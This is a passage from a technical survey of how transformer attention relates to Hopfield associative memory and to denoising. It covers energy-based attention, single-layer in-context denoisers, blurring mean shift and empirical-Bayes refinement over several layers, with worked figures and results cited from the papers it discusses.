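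For small β, Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, show that there is a single fixed point if β times the square of the largest singular value of the pattern matrix is below 2. In the example, this holds for β below about 0.7. They also estimate that for random patterns of length 1, the weights start to concentrate when β is around √d. An attention head has β = 1/√d, but if the entries of its queries and keys have variance 1, their lengths are about √d instead of 1, which puts the head close to this transition. Training can move it either way, just as it can adjust the bandwidth.

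*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* treats metastable states, which average several stored patterns, as a defect. That is correct for a memory that should return one exact item, but these states are useful for denoising token vectors. The stored patterns in self-attention are other tokens with their own deviations, which shrink only if the head averages several tokens.

### Sorting the heads of BERT

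Ramsauer and colleagues used these categories in 2020 to describe the heads of a pretrained BERT model. For each head, they counted how many of the largest attention weights are needed to reach a total of 0.9 and took the median over input sequences. For inputs of 512 tokens, they divided the heads into four classes:

| Tokens that receive 90% of the weight | Where such heads are common |
|---|---|
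| More than 256 | First layer |
| 64 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 16 to 64 | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

They interpreted the first class as averaging over nearly everything, the middle two as metastable states, and the last as small metastable states or retrieval of a single pattern. Because the broadest heads seemed to depend little on the input's details, they proposed replacing those heads with fixed Gaussian averages over positions.

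They also followed a smaller BERT model through training. Many heads in its middle layers switched to the narrowest class after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, about when the training loss dropped sharply. These heads then changed little for the rest of the 1.45 million steps. The researchers could not tell whether the switch helped the model or was a harmful side effect.

The classification is mostly of historical interest, and its labels overstate what it measures. The counts measure how widely a head spreads its weight after one update. They don't show that repeated updates would settle there, or that the chosen tokens resemble each other. The narrowest class includes heads that don't restore a damaged pattern, such as a head that always attends to the previous token, or one that places all its weight on an attention sink, a token that heads attend to when little else is relevant.

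### Separate value maps

Two matrices separate a real head from the memory: M = QᵀK, which determines the scores, and the value-output matrix OV, which determines what the head writes. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, work out what an energy requires of them. For one head and one token x, with the other tokens held fixed, their energy is

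E(x) = −√d log Σⱼ exp(xᵀMxⱼ / √d)

A gradient descent step of size 1 gives x + Σⱼ aⱼMxⱼ, where aⱼ are the usual attention weights. This is attention with a skip connection, except that M replaces OV. To get this form, the head must use one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both queries and outputs.

A head with any other OV generally has no energy at all. If an update follows the slope of an energy, its matrix of derivatives must be symmetric, because the second derivatives of a function do not depend on the order of differentiation. For an attention head, that matrix is

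OV · C · Mᵀ / √d

where C is the covariance of the attended token vectors under the attention weights. It is symmetric for every possible set of tokens only if OV is a multiple of M (leaving aside the case where M has rank one). A negative multiple moves the token uphill on the same energy, away from the patterns. When Alswaidan and Varner write that every attention head implicitly minimizes the Hopfield energy, they are relying on a derivation that sets the values equal to the keys. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, point out for linear attention, which omits the softmax, that a learned value matrix need not obey such a tie, and that this makes the model more flexible.

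*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) loosens the requirement by allowing OV = ηM, where η is an additional matrix that turns the path away from steepest descent. Without normalisation, sufficiently small steps still lower the energy if the symmetric part of η has no negative eigenvalues. With RMSNorm, the proof covers a much narrower choice, in which η is a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of the norm's learned factors.

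A head that satisfies the condition may still not denoise its input. The patterns in this energy are the vectors Mxⱼ, not the tokens xⱼ, so the head pulls x towards transformed copies of other tokens. These copies can point in quite different directions from the tokens, particularly since the symmetric part of M typically has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

### One step per layer

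The energy of Xu and colleagues also lacks the term ½‖x‖², which would turn the plain skip connection into the shrinking one described earlier. Without this term, the energy keeps falling as x grows and has no minimum, so a token can settle only in direction, after normalisation has removed its length.

A transformer layer makes one update instead of repeating it until it converges. In the example with β = 5, the first update from A reduces the second entry from 0.34 to 0.18, about halfway to the metastable state, and a second update reduces it to 0.10. The layer passes its result to a layer with different matrices, so the energy, if there is one, changes with depth. The fixed points describe where repeating a head's update would lead, which can be far from its result after a single pass.

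### When all tokens move at once

So far the patterns have stayed still while one token moved. In self-attention every token moves, so the keys change from layer to layer. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, define a joint energy for this case by adding up the log-sum-exp terms of all tokens. The downhill direction for token i then has two parts:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Qᵀkⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ Kᵀqⱼ

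The first term is ordinary attention with tied matrices, which moves token i according to the tokens it attends to. The second term depends on aⱼᵢ, the weight that other tokens place on token i, and moves token i's key towards their queries. It arises because token i also appears as a key in the other tokens' energies. Standard attention lacks this second term, so the proof that the joint energy falls does not apply to it.

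In a language model that reads from left to right, the second term would let later tokens change earlier ones, which the causal mask forbids. Dehmamy and colleagues therefore give each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and those before it. The first token settles by itself, the second settles once the first has stopped, and so on. This guarantee is weaker because a token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still moving, and it applies only when the same layer repeats many times.

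### Transformers built to obey an energy

The Energy Transformer includes the second term and applies one block repeatedly. Alongside attention, the block has a Hopfield module that compares each token separately with a set of learned patterns. Hoover and colleagues trained it to fill in images with about half of their patches hidden, using 12 updates per image. They used a step size of 0.1 because a step size of 1, as in an ordinary transformer, noticeably disturbed the descent.

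In the early updates, almost all the useful signal for the hidden patches came from attention. Later, attention contributed only a blurry signal, and the Hopfield module sharpened the patches. In this model, then, attention carried information from the visible patches, and the Hopfield module, whose stored patterns are fixed, did most of the restoring.

The Energy Transformer also did well on graphs, where each node serves as a token. It beat a standard graph transformer at detecting anomalous nodes in all 16 comparisons, which covered four datasets, two amounts of training data and two measures of accuracy. But descent to a fixed point can't explain much of this advantage, since the best settings used one update on three of the datasets and three updates on the fourth. It came first on two of five other graph benchmarks and last on one, where it classified 63.9% of small images correctly,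 against 74.8% for the best competitor. The second term also doubles the computation attention needs.

Dehmamy and colleagues compared three language models on web text. An ordinary GPT with 124 million parameters had a validation loss of 2.921 (lower is better). Their energy-based model, with 90 million, had a loss of 3.467, or a perplexity about 1.7 times as high. A third model, with 85 million parameters, repeated a single ordinary layer and had a loss of 3.454, which differs from the energy-based model's loss by well under the variation between training runs. Most of the gap between the energy-based model and the GPT therefore seems to come from reusing one layer at every depth, which a model must do to follow a single energy, and little from the form of the energy itself. Dehmamy and colleagues also note that the settings that guarantee that the energy decreases don't necessarily give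 the best models.

Xu and colleagues avoid that drawback by giving each layer its own energy. They trained models with 86 to 162 million parameters in the style of Meta's Llama language models, and replaced the attention layers with tied versions that have half as many parameters. Perplexity changed only slightly. The tied models needed a diagonal matrix added to M to perform well, probably because M also determines the output of a tied head, so a low-rank M can pass on only a few directions of a token vector, and the diagonal adds the rest.

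They then let each attention layer take two downhill steps while the other tokens stayed fixed. The tied models improved consistently, and some outperformed the ordinary baseline despite having fewer parameters. Applying an ordinary attention layer twice didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from the extra computation alone. A third step didn't help consistently. A model at the 256-million scale, with both attention and MLP layers derived from energies, also outperformed its Llama counterpart despite having fewer parameters, although it had two more layers.

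These models are tiny by current standards, and Xu and colleagues imposed the tie between the matrices instead of finding it in trained networks. Their results show that a language model can work well when its attention heads follow an energy. One could test whether heads in ordinary transformers come close to doing so by comparing OV with M in each head.

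## Single attention layers trained to clean a noisy vector

The memory energy requires a head's value-output matrix OV to be a multiple of its score matrix M. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, but Smart and colleagues found a task in which training produces it anyway. They gave a single attention layer some clean vectors and one noisy vector, and trained it to restore the noisy one. We can calculate the best possible answer to this task, so we can check how close the trained layer comes to it and how it gets there.

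### The task

Every prompt uses a new distribution, chosen at random from some family. The prompt contains a context of L clean vectors x₁, …, x_L from that distribution and one noisy vector y. Smart and colleagues made y by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each entry of another clean vector from the same distribution. The layer has to estimate that clean vector. It can't store the distribution in its weights, because the distribution changes with each prompt, so it has to rely on the context.

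The layer has one head and computes

f(y) = OV Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(yᵀMxⱼ)

The layer has no skip connection, so its output is just this average. The average also excludes the noisy vector, which avoids the usual problem of a noisy token giving itself a large weight. The vectors have 16 entries, and each context holds 500 of them. The layer's only parameters are the 512 entries of its two matrices. Smart and colleagues trained it from random weights on 800 prompts to minimize the squared distance between its output and the clean vector.

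### Random subspaces

In the simplest family, the clean vectors of each prompt lie in a random 8-dimensional subspace, with variance s² = 2 in each direction of it. The noise variance is 1. As described earlier, the posterior mean is then ⅔Py, where P is the projection onto the subspace. The layer doesn't know P, but it can get P from the context. Let X be the matrix with the context vectors as its columns. The average of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the context is XXᵀ/L. Its expected value is s²P, because the clean vectors have variance s² in every direction inside the subspace and zero outside it. Applying this average to y gives

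(1/L) XXᵀy = (1/L) Σⱼ (xⱼ·y) xⱼ ≈ s²Py

The sum in the middle is linear attention, which weights each context vector by its dot product with y. Multiplying it by 1/(s² + σ²) = ⅓ gives the posterior mean. The context supplies the subspace and the signal variance, so the layer's learned weights only have to supply this factor.

The expected squared errors given earlier for these numbers each have two parts, the signal that an estimate loses and the noise that it keeps:

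| Estimate | Signal lost | Noise kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, unchanged | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Py | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| ⅔Py | 1.78 | 3.56 | 5.33 |

Shrinking gives up some signal in exchange for a larger reduction in noise.

When Smart and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on this task, both matrices came out close to multiples of the identity, M ≈ βI and OV ≈ αI. The product αβ was 0.327, slightly below the ⅓ predicted for an unlimited context. With only L context vectors, XXᵀ/L fluctuates around s²P, which lowers the best scale to ⅓ divided by 1 + 9/L. For the training prompts, with L = 500, this gives 0.327, the same as the trained value.

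They then changed the prompts without retraining. The error approached the theoretical minimum as the context grew, and a layer trained on 8-dimensional subspaces also worked for other dimensions if the context was long enough. The derivation explains both results. The dimension d of the subspace doesn't appear in the ideal weights, and with a scale of ⅓ the fluctuations add an error of

d(d + 1)s⁴ / ((s² + σ²)L)

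For d = 8 this is 96/L, or about 0.2 with 500 context vectors and 4.8 with 20. For d = 12 it is 208/L, so larger subspaces need longer contexts.

### Why softmax attention can do the same

The derivation has no softmax, but a softmax layer can also solve the subspace task. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) builds on the fact that softmax attention over Gaussian tokens becomes a linear map as the context grows. If the tokens have mean zero and covariance Γ, the output approaches OV ΓMᵀy. In the subspace task Γ = s²P, so setting OV and M to scaled identities gives αβs²Py, the same as linear attention.

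In this limit only the product αβ matters. Halving α and doubling β changes nothing, so the best settings form a curve. Smart and colleagues mapped the loss over α and β and found such a curve, along which very different values of the two work about equally well.

With a finite context, some points in the valley are better than others. The trained softmax layer had β = 0.194 and α = 1.607, a product of 0.312. A large β concentrates the weights on few tokens. The effective number of tokens in an average is 1/Σⱼaⱼ², which for Gaussian tokens is roughly L exp(−β²s²‖Py‖²). For a typical y in this task, that is about 80 of the 500 tokens at β = 0.194, but only two or three at β = ⅓. A very small β requires a large α, which magnifies the random offset of the average. The trained layer therefore averages over many tokens, even though the same formula with a larger β would retrieve single tokens.

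### Spheres and clusters

In the second family, the clean vectors lie on a sphere of fixed radius inside a random subspace. As with stored patterns of equal length, the posterior mean weights each clean vector x by exp(x·y/σ²), here multiplied by the probability of x. The layer isn't given these probabilities, but its context contains samples from the distribution, and averaging over the samples accounts for them. Softmax attention with β = 1/σ² and α = 1 therefore approaches the posterior mean as the context grows. The same argument applies to any distribution of vectors with equal lengths.

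The posterior mean on a sphere points toward the sphere's nearest point to y, but its length is less than the radius and shrinks when y contains less information about the direction. For a circle of radius 1 and noise variance 0.1, if the part of y in the plane of the circle has length 1, the posterior mean has length 0.95. If that part has length 0.2, noise could easily have changed its direction, and the posterior mean has length 0.70.

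The third family consists of Gaussian clusters whose centres μₐ all have the same length. If each cluster has variance s² and all are equally likely, the posterior mean is

s²/(s² + σ²) · y + σ²/(s² + σ²) · Σₐ wₐμₐ, with wₐ proportional to exp(μₐ·y/(s² + σ²))

For narrow clusters, the first term is nearly zero and the context vectors can replace the centres, so the prediction is again β = 1/σ² and α = 1.

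Smart and colleagues report that the trained softmax layers came close to the theoretical minimum error on spheres and clusters, and that their weights were again close to scaled identity matrices. In the cluster task, however, the learned β was about 5.1, while the noise variance of 0.1 predicts 10. The width of the clusters lowers the ideal value to 1/(s² + σ²), but this explains 5.1 only if the clusters were about as wide as the noise. A more likely reason is that the loss again changes little with β in this range. With just two narrow clusters, centred on vectors of length 1 at right angles, halving β from 10 to 5 raises the expected squared error from about 0.019 to 0.023, compared with 1.6 for the noisy vector itself. A layer can therefore denoise well when β is off by a factor of two, so its weights don't reliably reveal the noise level.

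### One step against many

When its weight matrices are scaled identities, the trained softmax layer takes one gradient step from the noisy vector y on the log-sum-exp energy of its context. An associative memory would repeat this update until it converged. Smart and colleagues found that a single step gives better estimates than running the updates to convergence, whether they converge to a context vector or to another local minimum.

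The reason is easiest to see in the subspace task. With ideal weights, each update multiplies the part of the vector inside the subspace by ⅔. The expected squared error is 5.33 after one update and 6.52 after two. Further updates shrink the vector toward zero, where the error is 16, the same as without any denoising. The first update already balances lost signal against remaining noise, but each later update shrinks the vector again as if it were still as noisy as y.

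On the circle, vectors of length 1 and 0.2 in the same direction have posterior means of length 0.95 and 0.70. Repeated updates with an unlimited context take both vectors to the same point, at length 0.946, which removes the difference in certainty. With few context vectors, the energy also has separate minima around the circle, so the direction drifts too. Smart and colleagues illustrated this with 30 context vectors on a circle and three different starting points. In general, the context alone determines where the minima are, so the starting vector y affects the end point only by determining which minimum the iteration reaches. The posterior mean, by contrast, depends on the exact position of y.

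*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* derives when repeated denoising can distinguish two patterns. Suppose the clean vector is one of two equally likely points, and let λ be the distance between them divided by twice the noise's standard deviation σ. If λ is at most 1, repeating the optimal denoiser takes every starting vector to the midpoint between the two points. If λ is above 1, almost every vector ends at one of two stable points, which approach the true ones as λ grows. At λ = 1, repeating the denoiser discards information that a single step uses, so its expected squared error is σ², compared with about 0.45σ² for the single step.

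An experiment in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) seems to further strengthen the case against iteration. The task was to identify which of several stored patterns a noisy query came from. One trained attention step was right in 26% to 71% of cases, depending on the difficulty, while attention trained to run to convergence stayed at chance in all six settings. With 16 patterns in 64 dimensions and a noise level of 0.5, one step scored 46.5% and converged attention scored 6.7%. Guessing gives 6.3%, and the best possible method gives 58.1%.

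Sargolzaei attributes this failure to iteration itself because two different training methods gave the same result, but that goes too far. Two patterns of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so λ is 1.41 at a noise level of 0.5, and an iterated denoiser with the ideal weights could still distinguish them. The converged models also had identical scores at both noise levels, which suggests that training made them settle in one state regardless of the query. A second attention pass with its own weights, applied to what the first had left unexplained, did help. In a separate run, it raised accuracy from 46.0% to 55.5%, and four passes reached 58.1%.

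These results favour averaging over retrieval for denoising. The clean vector behind y is a new sample and generally isn't in the context, so even perfect retrieval returns a different vector. If a layer with ideal weights and a long context returned one context vector at random, with probabilities equal to the attention weights, its expected squared error would be exactly twice that of the average. The two approaches give nearly the same result only when the clean vectors are a few well-separated points, because the posterior mean is then close to one of them.

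### When the context is noisy too

The context vectors so far were clean, but a token in a transformer attends to others that have deviations of their own. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, use several layers for prompts in which every token is noisy. Noise in the context already changes what a single layer can do. According to *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, a head with scaled identities and an unlimited context of equally likely clusters computes

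α (βv · y + Σₐ wₐμₐ), with wₐ proportional to exp(βμₐ·y)

where v is the variance of the context vectors around their cluster centres. To weight the clusters correctly, β must be 1/(s² + σ²). If the context is clean, v = s², and the two terms then have the correct sizes only if the clusters have no width. If it is as noisy as y, v = s² + σ² and both terms get the same factor α. The posterior mean multiplies them by s²/(s² + σ²) and σ²/(s² + σ²), so one head matches it only if the clusters are exactly as wide as the noise.

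For two clusters with centres of equal length, the paper proves that no other matrices overcome this limit. Two heads are always enough. Linear attention can't reach the minimum error with any number of layers, because it can't adjust the cluster weights based on y.

The construction with two heads depends on where the clusters are, but skip connections make it possible to use the same weights for every pair of clusters. With suitable scales, a head and its skip connection produce

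y + σ²/(s² + σ²) · (y + Σₐ wₐμₐ)

This contains too much of y. A second head with all its weights at zero passes y unchanged through its own skip connection. The output matrix subtracts 2σ²/(s² + σ²) times that copy of y, leaving exactly the posterior mean.

The weights in these constructions are chosen rather than learned. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* tests training only numerically, in two dimensions, where gradient descent brought two heads close to the optimum.

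### A proof that gradient descent finds the denoiser

Li, Min and Vidal (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs*, prove that training succeeds for a related model. Their setting comes from diffusion models, which generate images by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. All tokens are noisy and belong to Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles. A layer with one softmax head predicts the noise in token xₚ as

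v (xₚ − Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ)

Training adjusts the score matrix, which starts at zero, and one number v for each noise level. Subtracting the average from the token xₚ lets the model control the two terms separately, whereas a lone head ties them together. If the average equals the cluster's centre μ, the best estimate of the noise is σ²/(s² + σ²) times xₚ − μ. Subtracting this estimate from the token gives the posterior mean for a known cluster. Diffusion models also rescale the data, which changes the constants.

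The proof follows the score matrix through training. Gradient steps raise the scores between tokens of the same cluster, while scores between different clusters stay small. By the end of training, each token places nearly all its weight on the tokens in its own cluster, spread almost evenly among them. Their average then estimates the cluster's centre, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens. Finding the right v is then a linear problem. With enough dimensions, tokens and training steps, the loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any model could reach, though rare clusters need more tokens and steps.

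In this solution, the softmax selects tokens from the same cluster, and averaging them cancels their noise. The vectors must be high-dimensional so that the scores can separate the clusters while staying nearly equal within each one.

Li and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on synthetic data with 64 dimensions, eight clusters and 256 tokens per prompt. The loss fell almost to the theoretical minimum, and the share of attention on tokens in the same cluster rose to nearly 1. They also trained a six-layer model on handwritten digits and made one digit rare. The quality of that digit improved more slowly, as the theory predicts, but many other models would probably behave the same way.

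The proof assumes gradient descent on the exact expected loss instead of a finite training set. It also keeps the cluster centres fixed during training, so the score matrix can learn them. In the experiments of Smart and colleagues, the centres change with every prompt, and the weights contain no information about them. The proof therefore doesn't show that gradient descent finds the solution of Smart and colleagues.

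### What the tasks build in

The scaled identities owe much to the symmetry of the task. Noise of equal size in every direction and distributions with random orientations give the layer no reason to treat any direction differently. If the noise instead has a covariance matrix N, the posterior mean weights a context vector x by

exp(xᵀN⁻¹y − ½xᵀN⁻¹x)

The ideal score matrix is then M = N⁻¹, which gives less influence to noisy directions, while OV remains the identity. M and OV are no longer multiples of each other, so the update no longer follows the steepest descent of the energy. It still points downhill because OV = NM and N has only positive eigenvalues. Correcting for length also becomes harder, since the context vectors must now have equal lengths measured by N⁻¹. Smart and colleagues list unequal noise, several heads and several layers among their next steps.

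A single attention head in a language model can't implement the learned solution, because its score matrix has low rank, while the toy layer's has full rank. O'Desky's eigenvalue result also rules out a score matrix close to a positive multiple of the identity. Several heads would have to implement the solution together, and these experiments, which used one head and 512 parameters, don't show whether they do.

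Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) show in *Attention-based PCA* that a related solution can emerge without training directly on denoising. They trained a softmax head to reproduce its own input tokens, which were Gaussian with no added noise. The value matrix was the identity, and the score matrix was λuuᵀ, where λ was fixed and only the vector u was trained. They prove that, with unlimited context, gradient descent from almost any starting point aligns u with the direction in which the tokens vary most. The head then outputs exactly the projection of each token onto that direction.

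This result depends on the restriction to one vector. The head can reproduce only one direction of each token, so it does best by choosing the direction with the most variance. If M and OV could be any matrices, the head could reproduce every token perfectly in the same limit, removing nothing, for example with OV = I and M equal to the inverse of the tokens' covariance matrix. An objective other than denoising can therefore lead attention to a projection, but here it does so because the head is too narrow to pass on the whole token.

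## Many noisy tokens cleaning one another over several layers

When every token is noisy, the vectors a head averages need cleaning as much as the one it updates. In the collective version of the claim, repeated averaging cleans them all together. Statisticians studied this procedure long before transformers existed and found that it removes noise for a few steps, then starts to remove the data.

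### Mean shift

Mean shift moves a point to the kernel-weighted average of the data around it. Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Fukunaga and Hostetler and describes two versions. In ordinary mean shift, the data stay fixed while one point moves, as in retrieval from an associative memory. In blurring mean shift, all data points move at once, and the next step averages the moved points:

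new xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2h²)

For vectors of equal length, this is self-attention without a skip connection, with scaled identities for all the matrices.

Gaussian data show the effect most simply. If the points have standard deviation s along some axis, one step multiplies it by s²/(s² + h²). With h = 1, standard deviations of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another become 2.7 and 0.1 after the first step, and 2.4 and 0.001 after the second. Two steps therefore keep 79% of the standard deviation along the wide axis and almost none along the narrow one. This is close to a projection, although no matrix specifies the subspace. However, the averaging selects directions only by how widely the data spread along them, so it also removes narrow directions that carry useful information.

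More steps eventually remove the wide direction too. *On the Convergence and Consistency of the Blurring Mean-Shift Process* (2013) recounts Cheng's 1995 proof that all points end up in one place if every pair has some influence on each other. A Gaussian kernel meets this condition at any bandwidth.

### Moving points back to a curved surface

In *Manifold Denoising* (2006), Hein and Maier applied this kind of averaging to points scattered around an unknown curved surface, or manifold. They treated the noise as diffusion. Particles that spread out at random for a time t (in suitable units) move by a Gaussian amount with variance 2t in every direction. Data with noise variance σ² therefore look like clean data that have diffused for a time σ²/2, and reversing the diffusion for the same time should clean them. Their algorithm approximates the reversal by repeatedly finding each point's nearest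 neighbours and moving the point towards their weighted average.

Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions adds 2dσ² to the expected squared distance between any two points, which makes the right neighbours hard to find when d is large. Hein and Maier placed 500 points on a sine curve in a 200-dimensional space and added noise with σ = 0.4. This noise adds 64 to each squared distance on average, while the squared distance between the two ends of the curve is only about 39. To cope with this, they set each point's weight on itself to zero and matched its bandwidth to the distance to its 25th-nearest neighbour. Ten steps then removed much of the noise.

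The steps also flattened the curve's bends and pulled its ends inwards, because a point's neighbours lie towards the inside of the curve at a bend and all on one side at an end. Even without noise, a mean-shift step with h = 0.3 moves every point on an evenly filled circle of radius 1 inwards by about 4.6%. In a test on handwritten digits, some images turned into a different digit because they lay closer to that digit's surface than to their own. Hein and Maier thought it very difficult to choose the right number of steps without prior knowledge. One of their rules is to stop when the points start to break up into separate groups.

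*Manifold Blurring Mean Shift Algorithms for Manifold Denoising* (Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2010) addresses part of the problem by moving points only at right angles to the surface. At each point, the method estimates the directions of the surface from the main directions in which nearby points vary, and subtracts the part of the mean-shift step along them. The points then can't slide together into clumps, and the ends stay in place. Cleaning handwritten digits with this method improved nearest-neighbour classification by up to 36%. But the inward pull at a bend is at right angles to the surface, so the correction doesn't remove it and early stopping still matters.

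An ordinary attention head can't make this correction on a curved surface, because the directions to preserve change from point to point but the head applies the same value-output matrix at every point.

### Tweedie's formula and the score

To reverse a diffusion, each point has to move along the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. The score points towards regions where the data are denser. Tweedie's formula relates it to the posterior mean. If ρ is the density of the clean vectors and N is the Gaussian density of the noise, the noisy vectors have the density

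p(y) = ∫ ρ(x) N(y − x) dx

Differentiating N(y − x) with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Dividing the result by p(y) turns the integral into an average over the possible clean vectors:

∇log p(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

Here E[x | y] is the posterior mean, so

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇log p(y)

The right-hand side contains only the density of the noisy vectors. So if we know σ² and have enough noisy tokens, we can estimate the posterior mean of each one from the tokens alone.

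Attention provides an estimate of the score. Place a Gaussian bump of variance 1/β on every token zⱼ and average the bumps to get an estimated density. By the same differentiation, its score at a point z is

β (Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ − z)

where aⱼ are the weights of a Gaussian attention kernel. The kernel average minus the current point is therefore the estimated score divided by β. The estimate is for a slightly blurred density, because the bumps add their own variance to the spread of the tokens. A larger β reduces the blur, but each average then depends on fewer tokens.

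### Refining the tokens, then querying them

In *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, Smart and colleagues use this to denoise N tokens yᵢ that all carry noise of known variance σ². Their method has two stages. Stage 1 starts with zᵢ = yᵢ and applies the same attention layer L times:

zᵢ ← (1 − η) zᵢ + η Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−β‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2)

The step size η lies between 0 and 1, so the skip connection shrinks the old vector. After L layers, the tokens zⱼ together form an estimate of the clean distribution.

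Stage 2 returns to the original noisy token, which a long skip connection has preserved, and uses it to query the refined tokens:

x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼzⱼ, with bᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖yᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is the posterior mean from the single-layer task, with the refined tokens replacing the clean context. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It estimates the distribution of the clean values from the noisy ones, then uses that estimate to correct each observation.

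The second stage is needed because tokens with the right distribution aren't the best individual estimates. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 2 and the noise has variance 1. Stage 1 has to multiply each entry by √(2/3), or about 0.82, to reduce the variance from 3 to 2. The posterior mean multiplies each entry by 0.67. The expected squared error per entry is 0.73 after Stage 1 and 0.67 for the posterior mean. The difference is larger when the clean data form two narrow clusters. Stage 1 has to move a token near the midpoint into one of the clusters, but the best estimate stays near the midpoint because the token could have come from either cluster.

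Smart and colleagues see attention residuals as a practical counterpart to the long skip connection. The developers of the Kimi models use these residuals to let layers read the outputs of earlier layers. They improve training stability and performance, but there could be many reasons for this other than access to a noisy original.

### How many layers the noise requires

A Stage 1 layer moves each token by η times the difference between the kernel average and the token, which is η/β times the estimated score. In the reversed diffusion, points move at a velocity equal to the score, so one layer covers η/β units of time. Removing noise of variance σ² takes σ²/2 units, so

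L · η/β ≈ σ²/2, or L ≈ βσ² / (2η)

With β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each layer covers 0.005 units of a total of 0.25, so the rule gives 50 layers. Smart and colleagues used the same β and σ² but smaller steps of η = 0.025, for which the rule gives 200 layers.

The blur from the kernel slows the process down. For a Gaussian cluster with clean variance s², they calculate the exact time as

σ²/2 + (1/2β) log(1 + σ²/s²)

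In the example, this raises the number of layers from 50 to 52 if s² = 1, and to 70 if s² = 0.01. If the clean data are a single point, the tokens approach it but never reach it.

The depth has to match the noise, because the update keeps removing variance after the noise is gone. If σ² were only 0.25, the same network would remove the noise in about 25 layers, and the other 25 would remove about 0.25 of the clean data's variance in each direction. Smart and colleagues don't claim that one fixed depth works best for all noise levels.

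The tokens alone don't determine the noise level either. Gaussian tokens with a total variance of 3 could be clean data of variance 2 with noise of variance 1, or the reverse. More layers also don't remove an error that all tokens share, because averaging leaves it in place.

### Effects of bandwidth, context and depth

Smart and colleagues first tested Stage 1 on 5,000 tokens from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25. In theory, the variance should fall linearly from 1.25 to 1, but it did so only for intermediate values of β. With a large β, each token had too few neighbours, and the tokens clumped together too early. With β = 1, the average covered too wide a region and denoising was slow, taking 1.9 times the ideal time according to the exact formula.

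They then ran both stages on two clusters centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error approached the theoretical minimum as the context and the number of layers grew, and levelled off near the predicted depth. Depth helped most when the noise made it unclear which cluster a token came from. Stage 1 alone could come close to the minimum, but only with a carefully tuned β. Adding Stage 2 made the result much less sensitive to β and reduced the number of layers or tokens needed to reach the same error. Stage 2 worked well even when the refined tokens had collapsed into small clumps, since an average over clumps in the right places is close to an average over the full distribution.

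To isolate the effect of refinement, they also applied Stage 2 directly to the noisy tokens. This causes an error that a longer context can't correct. The kernel adds variance σ² to tokens that already have noise of variance σ², so the estimated score is that of data with twice the noise variance. In the second coordinate, for example, both clusters are centred at 0 with variance 0.01. For σ² = 0.5 and unlimited tokens, the estimate without refinement keeps 50% of the noisy value, while the posterior mean keeps only 2%. Their expected squared errors are 0.13 and 0.01, respectively.

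The ablation shows that refinement beats a single step with a wide kernel, but not how it compares with a single step with a well-tuned narrow kernel. It therefore doesn't prove that denoising needs several layers. A single step can also reach the posterior mean if its kernel narrows as the number of tokens grows and it multiplies the difference from the kernel average by βσ², as Tweedie's formula requires. With β = 20 and σ² = 0.5, this factor is 10, so the step also magnifies any error in the average tenfold.

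### The recovery theorem and its limits

Smart and colleagues prove that a continuous version of the algorithm recovers the exact posterior mean when the number of tokens goes to infinity first, then a cut-off that excludes distant tokens, and finally β. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error for a finite number of tokens or layers. It covers any clean distribution that the smoothed reverse diffusion can recover, but Smart and colleagues verify this condition only for Gaussians. The posterior mean of Gaussian data is a linear function of the noisy vector plus a constant, so the one confirmed case doesn't require the softmax's ability to choose between clusters.

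As in kernel smoothing, the required number of tokens grows quickly with the dimension, because many of them must lie within the kernel's range. In 64 dimensions with β = 20 and σ² = 0.5, two noisy copies of the same clean vector have an expected squared distance of 64. At that distance, each token gives the other e⁻⁶⁴⁰ times the weight it gives itself, so the tokens barely move. Reducing β strengthens the interaction but blurs the density. Carreira-Perpiñán describes a similar problem in mean shift, where a tiny decrease in bandwidth can split high-dimensional data from one cluster into many. A head could avoid this problem by comparing tokens in only a few directions, but its query and key matrices would have to contain the right ones.

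### Tests on images

Rosu, Carin and Cheng, in *From Softmax to Score* (2025), prove that attention layers can carry out three denoising algorithms exactly. All three need a Gaussian kernel and a skip connection with an adjustable factor.

The first algorithm is a simplified form of Hein and Maier's method that uses the same bandwidth for every point. It corresponds to attention in which the weight matrices are scaled identities and no token attends to itself. Rosu and colleagues tested it by training six-layer models on sets of noisy handwritten digits. Each token was a whole image, represented by 784 pixel values, and training could adjust only one number per matrix. The noise was about as large as the spread of the data. The error on new images fell from layer to layer and was lower for models with more images in the context. This is direct evidence that trained attention layers can clean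 a set of tokens collectively, though the restriction to scaled identities left few other operations for the layers to learn.

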